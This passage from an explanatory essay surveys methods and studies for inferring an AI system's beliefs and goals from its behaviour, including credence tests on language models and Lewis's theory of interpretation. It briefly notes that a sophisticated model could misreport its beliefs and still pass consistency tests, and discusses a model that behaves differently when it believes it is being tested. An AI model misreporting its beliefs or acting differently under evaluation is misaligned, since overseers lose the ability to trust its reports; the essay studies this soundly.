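| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happens in training, and an AI system with either one would prefer B there, so the training data cannot change the odds between them. The models also agree about types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whose response to treatment at Z = 1 nobody has seen. With Z fixed at 1, the expected utilities of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8 in the first model, so the system would still choose B. In the second model they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it would switch to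 A.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Some decisions are still predictable. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two are equivalent. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

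Their first theorem gives the exact condition for an intervention that sets Z to z. Let c be whatever else the agent knows about the case, and let utility run from 0 to 1. Write m for P_d(c, z), the probability in training that c and z both hold, and n for 1 − P_d(z), the probability in training that Z has some other value. The lowest and highest expected utilities of decision d that fit the training data are:

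L_d = E_d[Y | c, z] × m / (m + n)

H_d = L_d + n / (m + n)

E_d[Y | c, z] is the average utility of d in training when c and z hold. The lower limit applies if d turns out as badly as possible in the cases that the intervention changes, and the upper limit applies if d turns out as well as possible in those cases. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d has L_d > H_d*, which means that the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*.

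In the medical example there is no further information c, so both denominators are 1. Among patients with Z = 1, A succeeds half the time and B always succeeds. These patients make up 0.4 of the total, so A's expected utility at Z = 1 can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and B's can be anything from 0.4 to 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. B could be better than A by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4.

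The result would be different if the intervention resembled training more closely. Let p be the proportion of training patients with Z = 1, and keep the same success rates among them. B's overall success rate is then at least p, and A's is at most 0.5p + 1 − p, so B is certain to look better to the agent when p is above two thirds. An observer can therefore predict behaviour in a new environment when the change affects few enough cases and the difference between the options is large enough.

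Bellot and colleagues also examine weaker assumptions. The table gives guaranteed lower limits on how much better one treatment is than the other in the agent's model. A positive limit would determine which treatment the agent chooses, and a limit of −1 means that the data provide no information.

| What the observer assumes | B compared with A | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and knows that Z is fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
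| As above, but its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It is grounded, but its real goal counts only 90 per cent or more of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that 90 per cent of new patients have Z = 1, but the observer doesn't know why | −0.55 | −1 |
| It knows that something about Z has changed, but the observer doesn't know what | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from random sampling, so the true worst cases may be slightly lower. The third row assumes nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the measured outcome, and both limits fall to −1, which is why inferring a world model still requires knowing what the agent wants.

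The last row holds for any training data. If the observer can't tell how the agent will interpret a change, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

Knowing more about the structure of the agent's world model helps the observer predict its choice. Suppose the observer knows that, in the agent's model, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The expected utilities at Z = 1 then equal the success rates among training patients with Z = 1, which are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the agent will choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also narrows the range. But the observer needs a reason to think the agent shares the assumption, and training behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

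### Whether the agent thinks it is being fair or causing harm

An agent's world model also determines what it believes would have happened if things had been different. Bellot and colleagues use this to define how fair a decision is from the agent's point of view. If Z marks membership of a protected group, the *counterfactual fairness gap* for people in group 0 is:

Υ(d) = E[Y_d if Z had been 1 | Z = 0] − E[Y_d | Z = 0]

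The agent regards the decision as fair to these people if the gap is 0, meaning it believes their expected outcome would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. Bellot and colleagues say that such an agent "intends" to be fair, although it could believe this without caring about fairness.

The medical table can illustrate the problem if Z stands for group membership instead of blood pressure. Treatment A works for one of the three types in group 0. In the first model, it would have worked for none of them had they been in group 1, so the gap is −1/3. In the second model, it would have worked for all three, so the gap is 2/3. These are the lowest and highest values that the theorem allows. In general, the gap can lie anywhere between −E[Y_d | Z = 0] and 1 − E[Y_d | Z = 0]. Because this range always includes 0, training behaviour can never show that the agent regards a decision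 as unfair. Nor can training behaviour show that the agent regards the decision as close to fair, since the range is always 1 wide.

The conclusion depends on the definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues also consider *direct discrimination*, which compares expected utilities when the protected attribute is set to each value and everything else stays fixed. An agent's behaviour does put some limits on its beliefs about direct discrimination.

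Harm raises a similar difficulty. B harms a patient, compared with A, if the patient does badly with B but would have done well with A. No patient receives both treatments under the same conditions, so the observer can't see how often this happens. In training, B works for everyone with Z = 1, so it harms none of them. Among the other patients, who make up 60 per cent of the total, each treatment works for one third. The agent could therefore believe that B harms anywhere from none of the patients, if both treatments work for the same third, to 20 per cent of all patients, if no patient in this group responds to both.

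In their introduction, Bellot and colleagues write that an agent's perception of fairness and harm "can provably not be inferred" from its behaviour alone. They prove this for counterfactual fairness, but for harm they prove only that behaviour leaves a range of possible values, which may be narrow enough to be useful.

### What the observer is free to vary

Richens and Everitt show that a causal model can be recovered from behaviour. This is consistent with these limits, under which behaviour does not determine the model, because the two results make different assumptions about what the observer can change.

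| Result | What the observer knows | What varies | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | The goals in training tasks and the real dynamics | The goal | What the agent thinks its actions do, if this stays the same across tasks |
| Richens and Everitt | The agent's utility | The environment, including mixtures of changes | A causal model of what affects the agent's utility |
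| Bellot and colleagues | The agent's utility and the effects of every decision in training | Only the agent's decision | A range of possible preferences in a new environment |

The medical example shows how one case turns into the other. Suppose the observer can have some patients take the second drug, and the AI system must choose one treatment for all of them. Without the drug, B is better by 0.2. If the system has the second model, it believes that A is better by 0.4 for patients who take the drug, so it should switch to A once more than a third of them do. If it has the first model, it should keep choosing B however many take the drug. A single choice made when every patient takes the drug would distinguish the two models.

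Between the two extremes, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent is also grounded in environments where somebody has fixed some of the variables, the bounds on its preferences are at least as tight as before and often tighter. Each such environment gives the observer more information about the parts of the agent's world model that training alone left open.

Some of the uncertainty about fairness would disappear too. An intermediate step in their proof, written for treatment A, gives:

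E[Y_A if Z had been 1 | Z = 0] = (E[Y_A with Z fixed at 1] − E_A[Y | Z = 1] × P(Z = 1)) / P(Z = 0)

An observer can learn every term on the right from training except the agent's expected utility for A when Z is fixed at 1. The observer could measure this by offering the agent a choice between A and an option of known value. If the answer is 0.2, the left-hand side is (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 0, and if it is 0.8, the left-hand side is 1. An observer who sees only training therefore cannot infer perceived fairness, but one who can run this experiment might be able to. The experiment would settle less about the agent's beliefs about harm, because they depend on how the effects of two treatments on the same patient are related, and fixing Z does not show this.

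For an AI system, the experimenter can make many of these changes in a simulation or describe them in the system's instructions. For the test to work, the system must understand the change and believe that it is real. Suppose a system with the second model is told that every patient takes the second drug, but gives this only a 0.2 chance of being true. It will still choose B, because B's expected advantage is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. An observer who assumes that the system believed what it was told would wrongly conclude that it has the first model.

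## Tests of belief attribution on language models

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one credence can account for many different answers from a language model. They asked a model about the same patient sixteen times, each time in a fresh conversation so that no answer influenced another. They then inferred a credence from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. This experiment would be hard to run on people, because they remember what they said and try to stay consistent.

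### One number behind sixteen answers

The test cases come from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each case.

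Three of the prompts ask how likely the unknown fact is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these leaves the model to judge the stakes, for example by asking only whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 present four trade-offs, each in three ways. The table shows one trade-off as it appears in the kidney cases.

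| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Cost of errors | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

An agent that maximises expected points, or minimises expected loss, should treat all three alike and say yes when its credence is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. The other trade-offs replace the 4 with 2, 9 or 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 10 and 5 per cent.

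Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a single credence z in each case. For yes-or-no prompt j, the choice rule is:

log odds of "yes" = cⱼ + bⱼ × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the log odds of z, log[z / (1 − z)], and the researchers fit cⱼ and bⱼ to the model's answers. The model's threshold for that prompt is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which occurs when logit(z) equals −cⱼ/bⱼ. The slope bⱼ sets how sharply its answers change there. With a threshold of 0.2 and a slope of 2, for example, the model answers yes with probability 0.88 if z is 0.4 and 0.16 if z is 0.1. The softmax rule is slightly different, because its log odds rise in proportion to the credence itself, but it also describes noisy choices around a threshold, and bⱼ has a similar role to β.

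For the stated probability, the rule is:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution over numbers from 0 to 1 with an average of z, and the statements vary less as φ increases. The rule fixes the scale of z by assuming that the model's statements match its credence on average. If a model always stated half its credence, the inferred z would be half the model's actual credence, and the fitted thresholds would shift to match.

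Two further assumptions make the test harder to pass. The answers must be independent once z is fixed, so z alone has to account for any correlation between them. The slope bⱼ must also be positive, so that "yes" becomes steadily more likely as z rises. Without some restriction of this kind, one number could encode any pattern of answers in its digits.

The prior over z also comes from the data. Smolin and Wilder fit it, along with the other settings, to about 64 per cent of the cases, and use another 16 per cent to decide when to stop fitting. In the remaining 20 per cent, they apply Bayes' rule to some of the model's answers to predict the rest. An interpreter who can collect hundreds of similar cases therefore doesn't have to guess what credences the system is likely to have.

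### How well the number predicts

In one test, Smolin and Wilder used the three statements of probability to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is the fraction of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks correctly, counting only pairs in which the model's real answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

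High concordance alone is not strong evidence of a belief. All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile, so a simple formula based on age and blood pressure might also predict which patients the model would screen. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried to predict answers in framings and domains that they had left out of the fitting. For this they used one rule for all the decisions with an instructed threshold τ:

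log odds of "yes" = c + b × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted c and b to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, and then left out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predicted ranking of cases stayed close to perfect, and the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. A formula based on patients' ages could not have made these predictions, because it doesn't apply to Werewolf. The weaker models' answers were considerably harder to predict when c and b had been fitted to other framings or domains.

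For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance obtained from all the other answers. The share was lower for weaker models. Performance here means concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For instance, if all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 per cent.

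The fitted thresholds show whether a model also follows the instructions in its prompt. In the strongest models they were close to the instructed thresholds, which gives some support to the scale of z. If a model stated half its credence but applied an instructed threshold of 20 per cent to its full credence, its fitted threshold would be 10 per cent. However, a model would pass this check if it applied the threshold to the number it would state, whatever its credence.

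Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher credence to say yes when the prompt described a bet. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 per cent but declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, even though the bet is worth taking at any credence above 33 per cent. If the model reliably accepts such bets once its credence passes 70 per cent, its answers still fit a single credence, and only its threshold is too high. Smolin and Wilder do not call the high threshold irrational, because a dislike of risk could produce it. The trade-off between belief and desire therefore remains even when the prompt states the payoffs.

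### Different reasoning, different credences

A language model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time, and the reasoning can change its credence. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to discuss how likely the unknown fact was, without asking for a number. They sampled five discussions for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each discussion, which gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

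About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a single case depended on which reasoning text came before the answer. This share would be 0 if the text made no difference and 1 if every answer after the same text were identical. Because it covers only variation within a case, half can be a very small amount, for example when a model's answers about one patient all lie between 0.10 and 0.14.

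In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models all 16 prompts after each of 20 reasoning texts per case. Answers given after one text predicted other answers after the same text better than they predicted answers after a different text, sometimes by a large margin. Even across different texts, the predictions were better than guessing. So the credence belongs partly to the model and partly to the *instance*, which is the model together with the text in its context window. An interpreter who wants to explain what an agent did in one run should look for evidence of its credence from that run, since the credence may be different in a new conversation. Both models in this experiment were well below the strongest in the study, and the split between model and instance may be different in the strongest models.

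### Information that the stated belief leaves out

A stated probability can predict decisions well and still omit something the model has used. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what a stated belief must satisfy if it is to be the belief behind an agent's decisions, whatever the agent wants. They do not require the agent to choose perfectly. It chooses a probability λₐ for each action a so as to maximise:

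Σₐ λₐ × EU(a) − C(λ)

C penalizes some probability distributions over the actions. One choice of C gives the softmax rule. Another gives an agent that trades off expected utility against departure from a default behavior, a tradeoff that many methods of training language models also make.

Such an agent's belief must meet two conditions. The first is *sufficiency*: once an observer knows the agent's credence, its action provides no further information about the true state of the world. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. If 45 per cent of those it diagnoses as ill have the disease, against 20 per cent of those it diagnoses as healthy, the diagnoses contain information that the 30 per cent figure leaves out. The second condition is that as the credence rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill.

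Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind meets both conditions if it states its real credence. Conversely, if a model's statements and decisions meet both conditions, some agent of essentially this kind could hold the stated belief and behave the same way. The proof allows any utilities that depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If utilities could also depend on the rest of the patient's record, any behaviour could be explained without a belief, by an agent that liked whatever it did for each patient.

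When the question has only two answers, such as ill or healthy, both conditions depend only on how the stated numbers rank the patients. A model that reported the square of each credence, such as 0.25 for 0.5, would therefore do as well as one that reported its credences accurately. The test can show that a stated probability is not the belief behind the decisions, but it cannot show that a model stating 0.3 has a credence of 0.3. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and pass.

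The test covered four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix this.

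The failures varied in size. Adding Llama's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 per cent on average. For each of the other three models, the average reduction was about 5 or 6 per cent, and for two of them the range of uncertainty included zero. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weak version of it, and Llama failed on fever.

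The sufficiency failures don't necessarily mean that a model withheld anything. If different reasoning leads to different credences, the conversation that produced the probability and the one that produced the diagnosis may contain different errors. An observer who sees both results then has two imperfect readings of the same patient, which are usually more informative than one. An action could therefore add information even if every instance acted on exactly the credence it would have stated. Smolin and Wilder's model allows for this noise by treating each answer as a rough measurement of z. They estimated that for highly capable models, the information left over in the decisions was below 5 per cent in relative terms.

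Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities agree with one another. If a model estimates that half of all patients like this one have a certain symptom, and that the disease affects 40 per cent of patients with the symptom and 20 per cent of those without it, the model should put the overall chance of disease at 30 per cent. The models typically departed from this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the real data did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. This is a problem for BToM, which assumes that the agent revises its credences by Bayes' rule. A credence may predict a language model's current decision, but updating that credence by Bayes' rule may give the wrong value after the next piece of evidence.

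### Contracts, bets and searches

A model's decisions can fit its credences about its own success even when those credences are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine contracts to write a piece of code, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The researchers arranged the tasks so that half were within the model's ability. Before each decision, the model stated how likely it was to succeed. Every model overestimated its chances, and continued to do so after repeated failures. But in nearly all decisions, the model accepted the contract if its stated chance of success was above a threshold and declined otherwise.

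Barkan and colleagues then used the thresholds to estimate what the models wanted. If a model with profits of w dollars is indifferent at a stated chance of p, then:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and a model with no profits yet accepts a one-dollar bet only when the probability of winning is above 0.6, the equation gives u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar therefore lowers the model's utility one and a half times as much as winning a dollar raises it. By this method, all the models were risk-averse.

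A model that doesn't mind risk but states 0.6 when its credence is 0.5 would have the same threshold and make the same choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept far fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, while its stated chances of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of strong risk aversion, but the model may instead have learned to discount its own estimates. The researchers also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, which may also explain some of the caution. The threshold result needs care too, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the decisions as well as possible, and almost any low threshold will fit a model that accepts almost everything.

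Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between statements and actions. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probabilities and asked them to bet so as to maximise a stated utility function. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated credence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The bets were fairly stable, since the sides each model chose under a linear utility function had a correlation of about 0.9 with those it chose under a logarithmic one.

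Reasonable updating towards the market's probabilities wouldn't explain these results. If a model starts at 0.8 and the market's probability is 0.6, moving partway towards the market might leave the model at 0.7, and "yes" would still be the better bet. A mistake about prices is more plausible. A model with a credence of 0.7 should bet on "no" when the market's probability is 0.8, because "yes" is overpriced, but a model that simply backs the more likely outcome will bet on "yes". Pal and colleagues first checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but that check would miss this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

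In two other experiments, the connection between credence and action was weak but usually in the right direction. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question, and they tended to do so more often when their credence was low, though for some models there was almost no relationship. In the other, when a user told models that an answer was wrong, they were moderately more likely to stand by answers in which they had more confidence. How well a model's credences matched the facts did not reliably predict whether it acted on them.

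Differences in models and standards explain some of the apparent conflict between these results and Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues used older models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models are harder to predict. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet at the stated credence, so a model that accepts bets only at overly favorable prices counts as inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fits a threshold for each prompt, so the same model would count as coherent.

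How researchers prompt a model also affects how well its credences match its behaviour. When Pal and colleagues told models to end their answers with a percentage, the models' credences better matched how readily they later changed those answers. The improvement was about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured credence by repeated sampling. In the contract experiment, the model stated the chance immediately before its decision in the same reply, so asking for a number may have helped produce the consistency it was meant to measure. Smolin and Wilder avoided this by using separate conversations, but telling a model to screen patients above 20 per cent still encourages it to write down a probability before it decides.

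*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) is further evidence against assuming that models act on what they state. The models it tested gave informative confidence levels, but they mostly kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they would have done better to abstain. Kumaran (2026) raises a different worry in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. If stated confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to its answer, it could predict the model's decisions very well without being its credence that the answer is right.

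### An agent's map of its surroundings

An interpreter can look for beliefs inside the system instead of relying on its statements. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were less efficient on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

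When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. An inverse planner would probably infer that the model wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from games, and did not fully suppress the association. Telling the model that the key is worthless and checking whether it still goes to the key would help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a habit.

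To find out what the model believed about the grid, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less reliable about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the grid decoded by the probe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid were efficient on the decoded one. This suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were sensible moves given the model's imprecise beliefs about where things were.

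That conclusion is plausible but not secure, because with only four possible moves, some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, with 87 per cent efficient on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to name one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, more moves fit the decoded maps than the real grid, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as efficient.

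If the model uses the map, changing the activations should change its moves. In preliminary experiments, the moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the move. Altering a single layer near the places where they had read the map had no effect. The probe found information about the grid, but the experiments do not establish that the model used that information to choose its moves.

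### Payoffs given and payoffs unknown

In most of these studies, the researchers told the system what to pursue. The table compares how each study obtained the belief and the desire.

| Study | Source of the belief | Source of the desire | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Inferred from several answers | Instructed in 12 of 13 decisions | Single |
| Yamin and colleagues | Stated by the model | Left open | Single diagnosis, with an option to defer |
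| Barkan and colleagues | Stated by the model | Instructed payoffs, with attitude to risk inferred | A series of contracts |
| Pal and colleagues | Stated, sampled or read from output probabilities | Instructed | Bets, searches and replies to a challenge |
| Arghal and colleagues | Decoded from activations | Instructed | Many steps |

A model's credence is much easier to infer when its instructions fix the payoffs, for example by stating a probability threshold for acting. Suppose a model screens a patient when told to screen if the probability of disease is above 10 per cent, but declines when the threshold is 20 per cent. If it follows both instructions, its credence that the patient has the disease is between 10 and 20 per cent. Without a stated threshold, a decision to screen could come from a high credence or from a strong aversion to missing a case.

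Smolin and Wilder's one open-ended decision, whether to screen, still allows an inference about a model's desires. If a model's fitted threshold for screening were 0.15, the model would be treating a missed case as 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a needless test. This ratio depends on the scale of the stated probabilities. If the model's real credences were twice what it states, its real threshold would be 0.3 and the ratio only about 2.3.

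Yamin and colleagues did not specify the payoffs, so their test cannot determine the size of a credence. The other studies can provide more information about size if the system adopts the payoffs in its instructions. That assumption is reasonable for a question about a stranger's kidneys, where nothing suggests that the model has a stake in the answer. It is less reasonable for an agent that may have its own aims, which is when a developer most wants to know what the agent believes. Good predictions from instructed payoffs do not show how an agent's credences combine with desires that nobody gave it. Wilder, in an essay on whether language models have beliefs, acknowledges that the work so far concerns simple tasks, with one unknown fact and few possible actions, and that harder settings still need testing.

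A search of the research literature in October 2026 found no study that infers an AI agent's beliefs and goals together from its actions over many steps. Such a study may still exist, since new work in this area appears quickly. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) came out that month.

Several studies have done part of what is needed to infer a language model's goals and beliefs together from a series of actions. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a language model acquired in training, but it infers only rewards, not credences. It notes that such methods have rarely been used to audit language models. Gelpí and colleagues inferred the food preferences of a character played by a language model, but from four separate meals. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*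 infers goals and beliefs together over many steps, but it infers those of simulated people, with the language model helping to interpret them.

A full test would probably need a setting like the food-truck walk, where the agent cannot see everything and has to go and look. Arghal and colleagues deliberately avoided such settings because they had found that language model agents, including leading ones, did badly on grids they could see only in part and often retraced their steps for no good reason. When an agent turns back, an observer using BToM infers that it has learned that something it wanted was missing. That inference would be wrong if the agent had simply lost track of where it had been. The effect of reasoning on credences creates a similar difficulty. BToM lets beliefs change only when the agent sees something new, but a language model can also change course because its latest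 reasoning reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

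## Whether the output counts as an interpretation of the AI system

Even a study that inferred an AI agent's beliefs and goals together, from many steps of behaviour, would produce only a probability distribution over hypotheses that somebody had written down. Whether that distribution counts as an interpretation of the system depends on what an interpretation must include and what it takes to have a belief. David Lewis's theory of radical interpretation is a useful comparison because Lewis also described beliefs and desires as probabilities and utilities.

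### Lewis's principles and the parts of the model

In 1974, Lewis proposed two principles for working out what a person, Karl, believes and wants. *Rationalisation* requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for his behaviour, so that whatever he does has the highest expected utility of his options. *Charity*, as Elliott explains Lewis's version, requires that a single way of learning from evidence could account for both our beliefs and Karl's, and that a single set of basic values could account for both our desires and his.

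| In Lewis's theory | In BToM |
|---|---|
| Karl's actions make sense given what he believes and wants | The planner and the softmax choice rule |
| Karl learns from evidence much as we do | Bayes' rule, applied to what the student sees |
| Karl's starting beliefs and basic values are intelligible to us | The prior over initial credences and utilities |
| Karl's sentences have meanings | No counterpart |
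| Karl's inner states cause his behaviour | No counterpart |

Elliott argues that the 1974 paper has misled many readers. Some treat Charity as a test of Karl's beliefs against his evidence, and Rationalisation as a separate test of his beliefs against his choices. In Lewis's later work, a system of beliefs and desires has a single role that connects evidence to action. If the interpreter assigns Karl credences P and utilities U, then any evidence e he might receive, including evidence he never gets, should put him in a state with credences P(· | e) and the same utilities, and he should act accordingly. For example, Karl may never see a clown, but part of what makes it true that he fears clowns is that he would run if he saw one.

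BToM does well by this standard, since each of its hypotheses predicts what the student would do, whatever he might have seen. But the data cover only what he did see, and nobody can repeat Karl's morning and show him something else. Researchers can do this with a language model because it starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They can give it one piece of evidence, reset it, and give it another. In this respect, Lewis's theory is easier to apply to a language model than to a person.

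### What the model leaves out

Lewis's interpreter has to find out which propositions Karl, the person being interpreted, has attitudes to, whereas a modeller using inverse planning decides this in advance. Lewis did allow presumptions about content. He thought, for example, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. But a strange enough life could overturn such presumptions. In inverse planning, a desire the modeller didn't list has a probability of zero, and no behaviour can raise it.

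The modeller's categories can also misrepresent what the system believes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give an example from research on a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who looked inside the model got very different results depending on whether they classified the game by colour or by whose turn it was. A modeller whose hypotheses mention only black and white would describe the system's beliefs in those terms even if the system tracked the board differently.

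The basic model also doesn't interpret language. Lewis wanted to interpret Karl's sentences as well as Karl himself, but the student in BToM never speaks. LaBToM does handle sentences, but they are an observer's statements about the player, in words whose meaning the programmers already know. Leaving out the agent's own sentences matters little when the agent is a student looking for food, but it matters a great deal when the agent is a system that acts mainly by writing.

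Suppose a language model calls an event "likely". It may have credence 0.9 and use the word only above 0.8, or have credence 0.6 and use it for anything above 0.5. In a full interpretation, each hypothesis would specify both the model's credence and how it uses "likely", and other behaviour, such as bets, would help decide between the hypotheses. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of their words from human language. That would be a good reason to assume that "kidney" means kidney, but it would not show how confident a particular model has to be before it says "likely".

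Lewis's interpreter may also use every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain. Lewis took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, and identified them by the role they typically play in creatures of the same kind. Karl might therefore believe he is a fool, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief, because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in other people. According to Elliott, readers who think Lewis reduced belief to patterns of behaviour have misunderstood him.

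Suppose that in thousands of conversations, an activation pattern appears when a model has evidence of a test and makes it act as if it were being tested. In one further conversation, the pattern appears but does not affect what the model does. Inverse planning applied to that conversation would find no sign that the model believes it is being tested. An interpreter who followed Lewis could still attribute that belief to the model, provided the thousands of other conversations were the right comparison.

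### Evidence of a belief, or part of what it is to have one

The posterior may be evidence about a state that the system has or lacks regardless of what anyone infers, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature. If interpretationism is right, the calculation may instead partly spell out what it is to have the state. Elliott attributes a strong form of this second view to Davidson. Lewis combined elements of both views. He held that a rational role helps to define belief, but that the belief itself is the inner state that fills the role.

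The constitutive view cannot apply to the posterior as it stands. After one walk, the probability that the agent wants M was 0.83 with one prior and 0.35 with another, but the agent's desires do not depend on the interpreter's prior or on whether the interpreter watches a second walk. An interpretationist should therefore say that a desire consists in how well attributing it fits everything the agent is disposed to do, and treat a posterior based on a few actions as evidence of that fit. The two views are then similar in practice, as long as more behaviour could settle what the agent wants.

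Different hypotheses about an agent's beliefs and desires can predict the same behaviour. For example, a bettor's choices might fit both a credence of 0.75 in an event and a credence of 0.5 with payoffs that count three times as much if the event happens. If beliefs exist independently of interpretation, an interpreter who cannot separate these hypotheses is missing a fact about the agent, and evidence from inside the system might help. If beliefs consist in fit with behaviour, there is no further fact to find, and it is indeterminate which credence the agent has.

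Lewis compared the contents of beliefs and desires to the numbers on a temperature scale. Interpreters assign contents to inner states to keep track of the states' causes and effects, and more than one assignment may do this equally well, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Lewis expected presumptions about reasonable beliefs and values to rule out most rival interpretations, but where two were still tied for best, he accepted that it was indeterminate which was true.

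An interpreter should report ignorance and indeterminacy differently. Assigning each bettor a probability of 0.5 is a sensible way to express ignorance. If the matter is indeterminate, there is no hidden fact to assign a probability to, and the interpreter should report what all the acceptable interpretations share. Suppose the interpreter accepts only interpretations in which a payoff counts at most three times as much in one outcome as in the other. The bets then fit any credence from 0.5 to 0.9. It is determinate that the agent considers the event at least as likely as not, but indeterminate whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.8.

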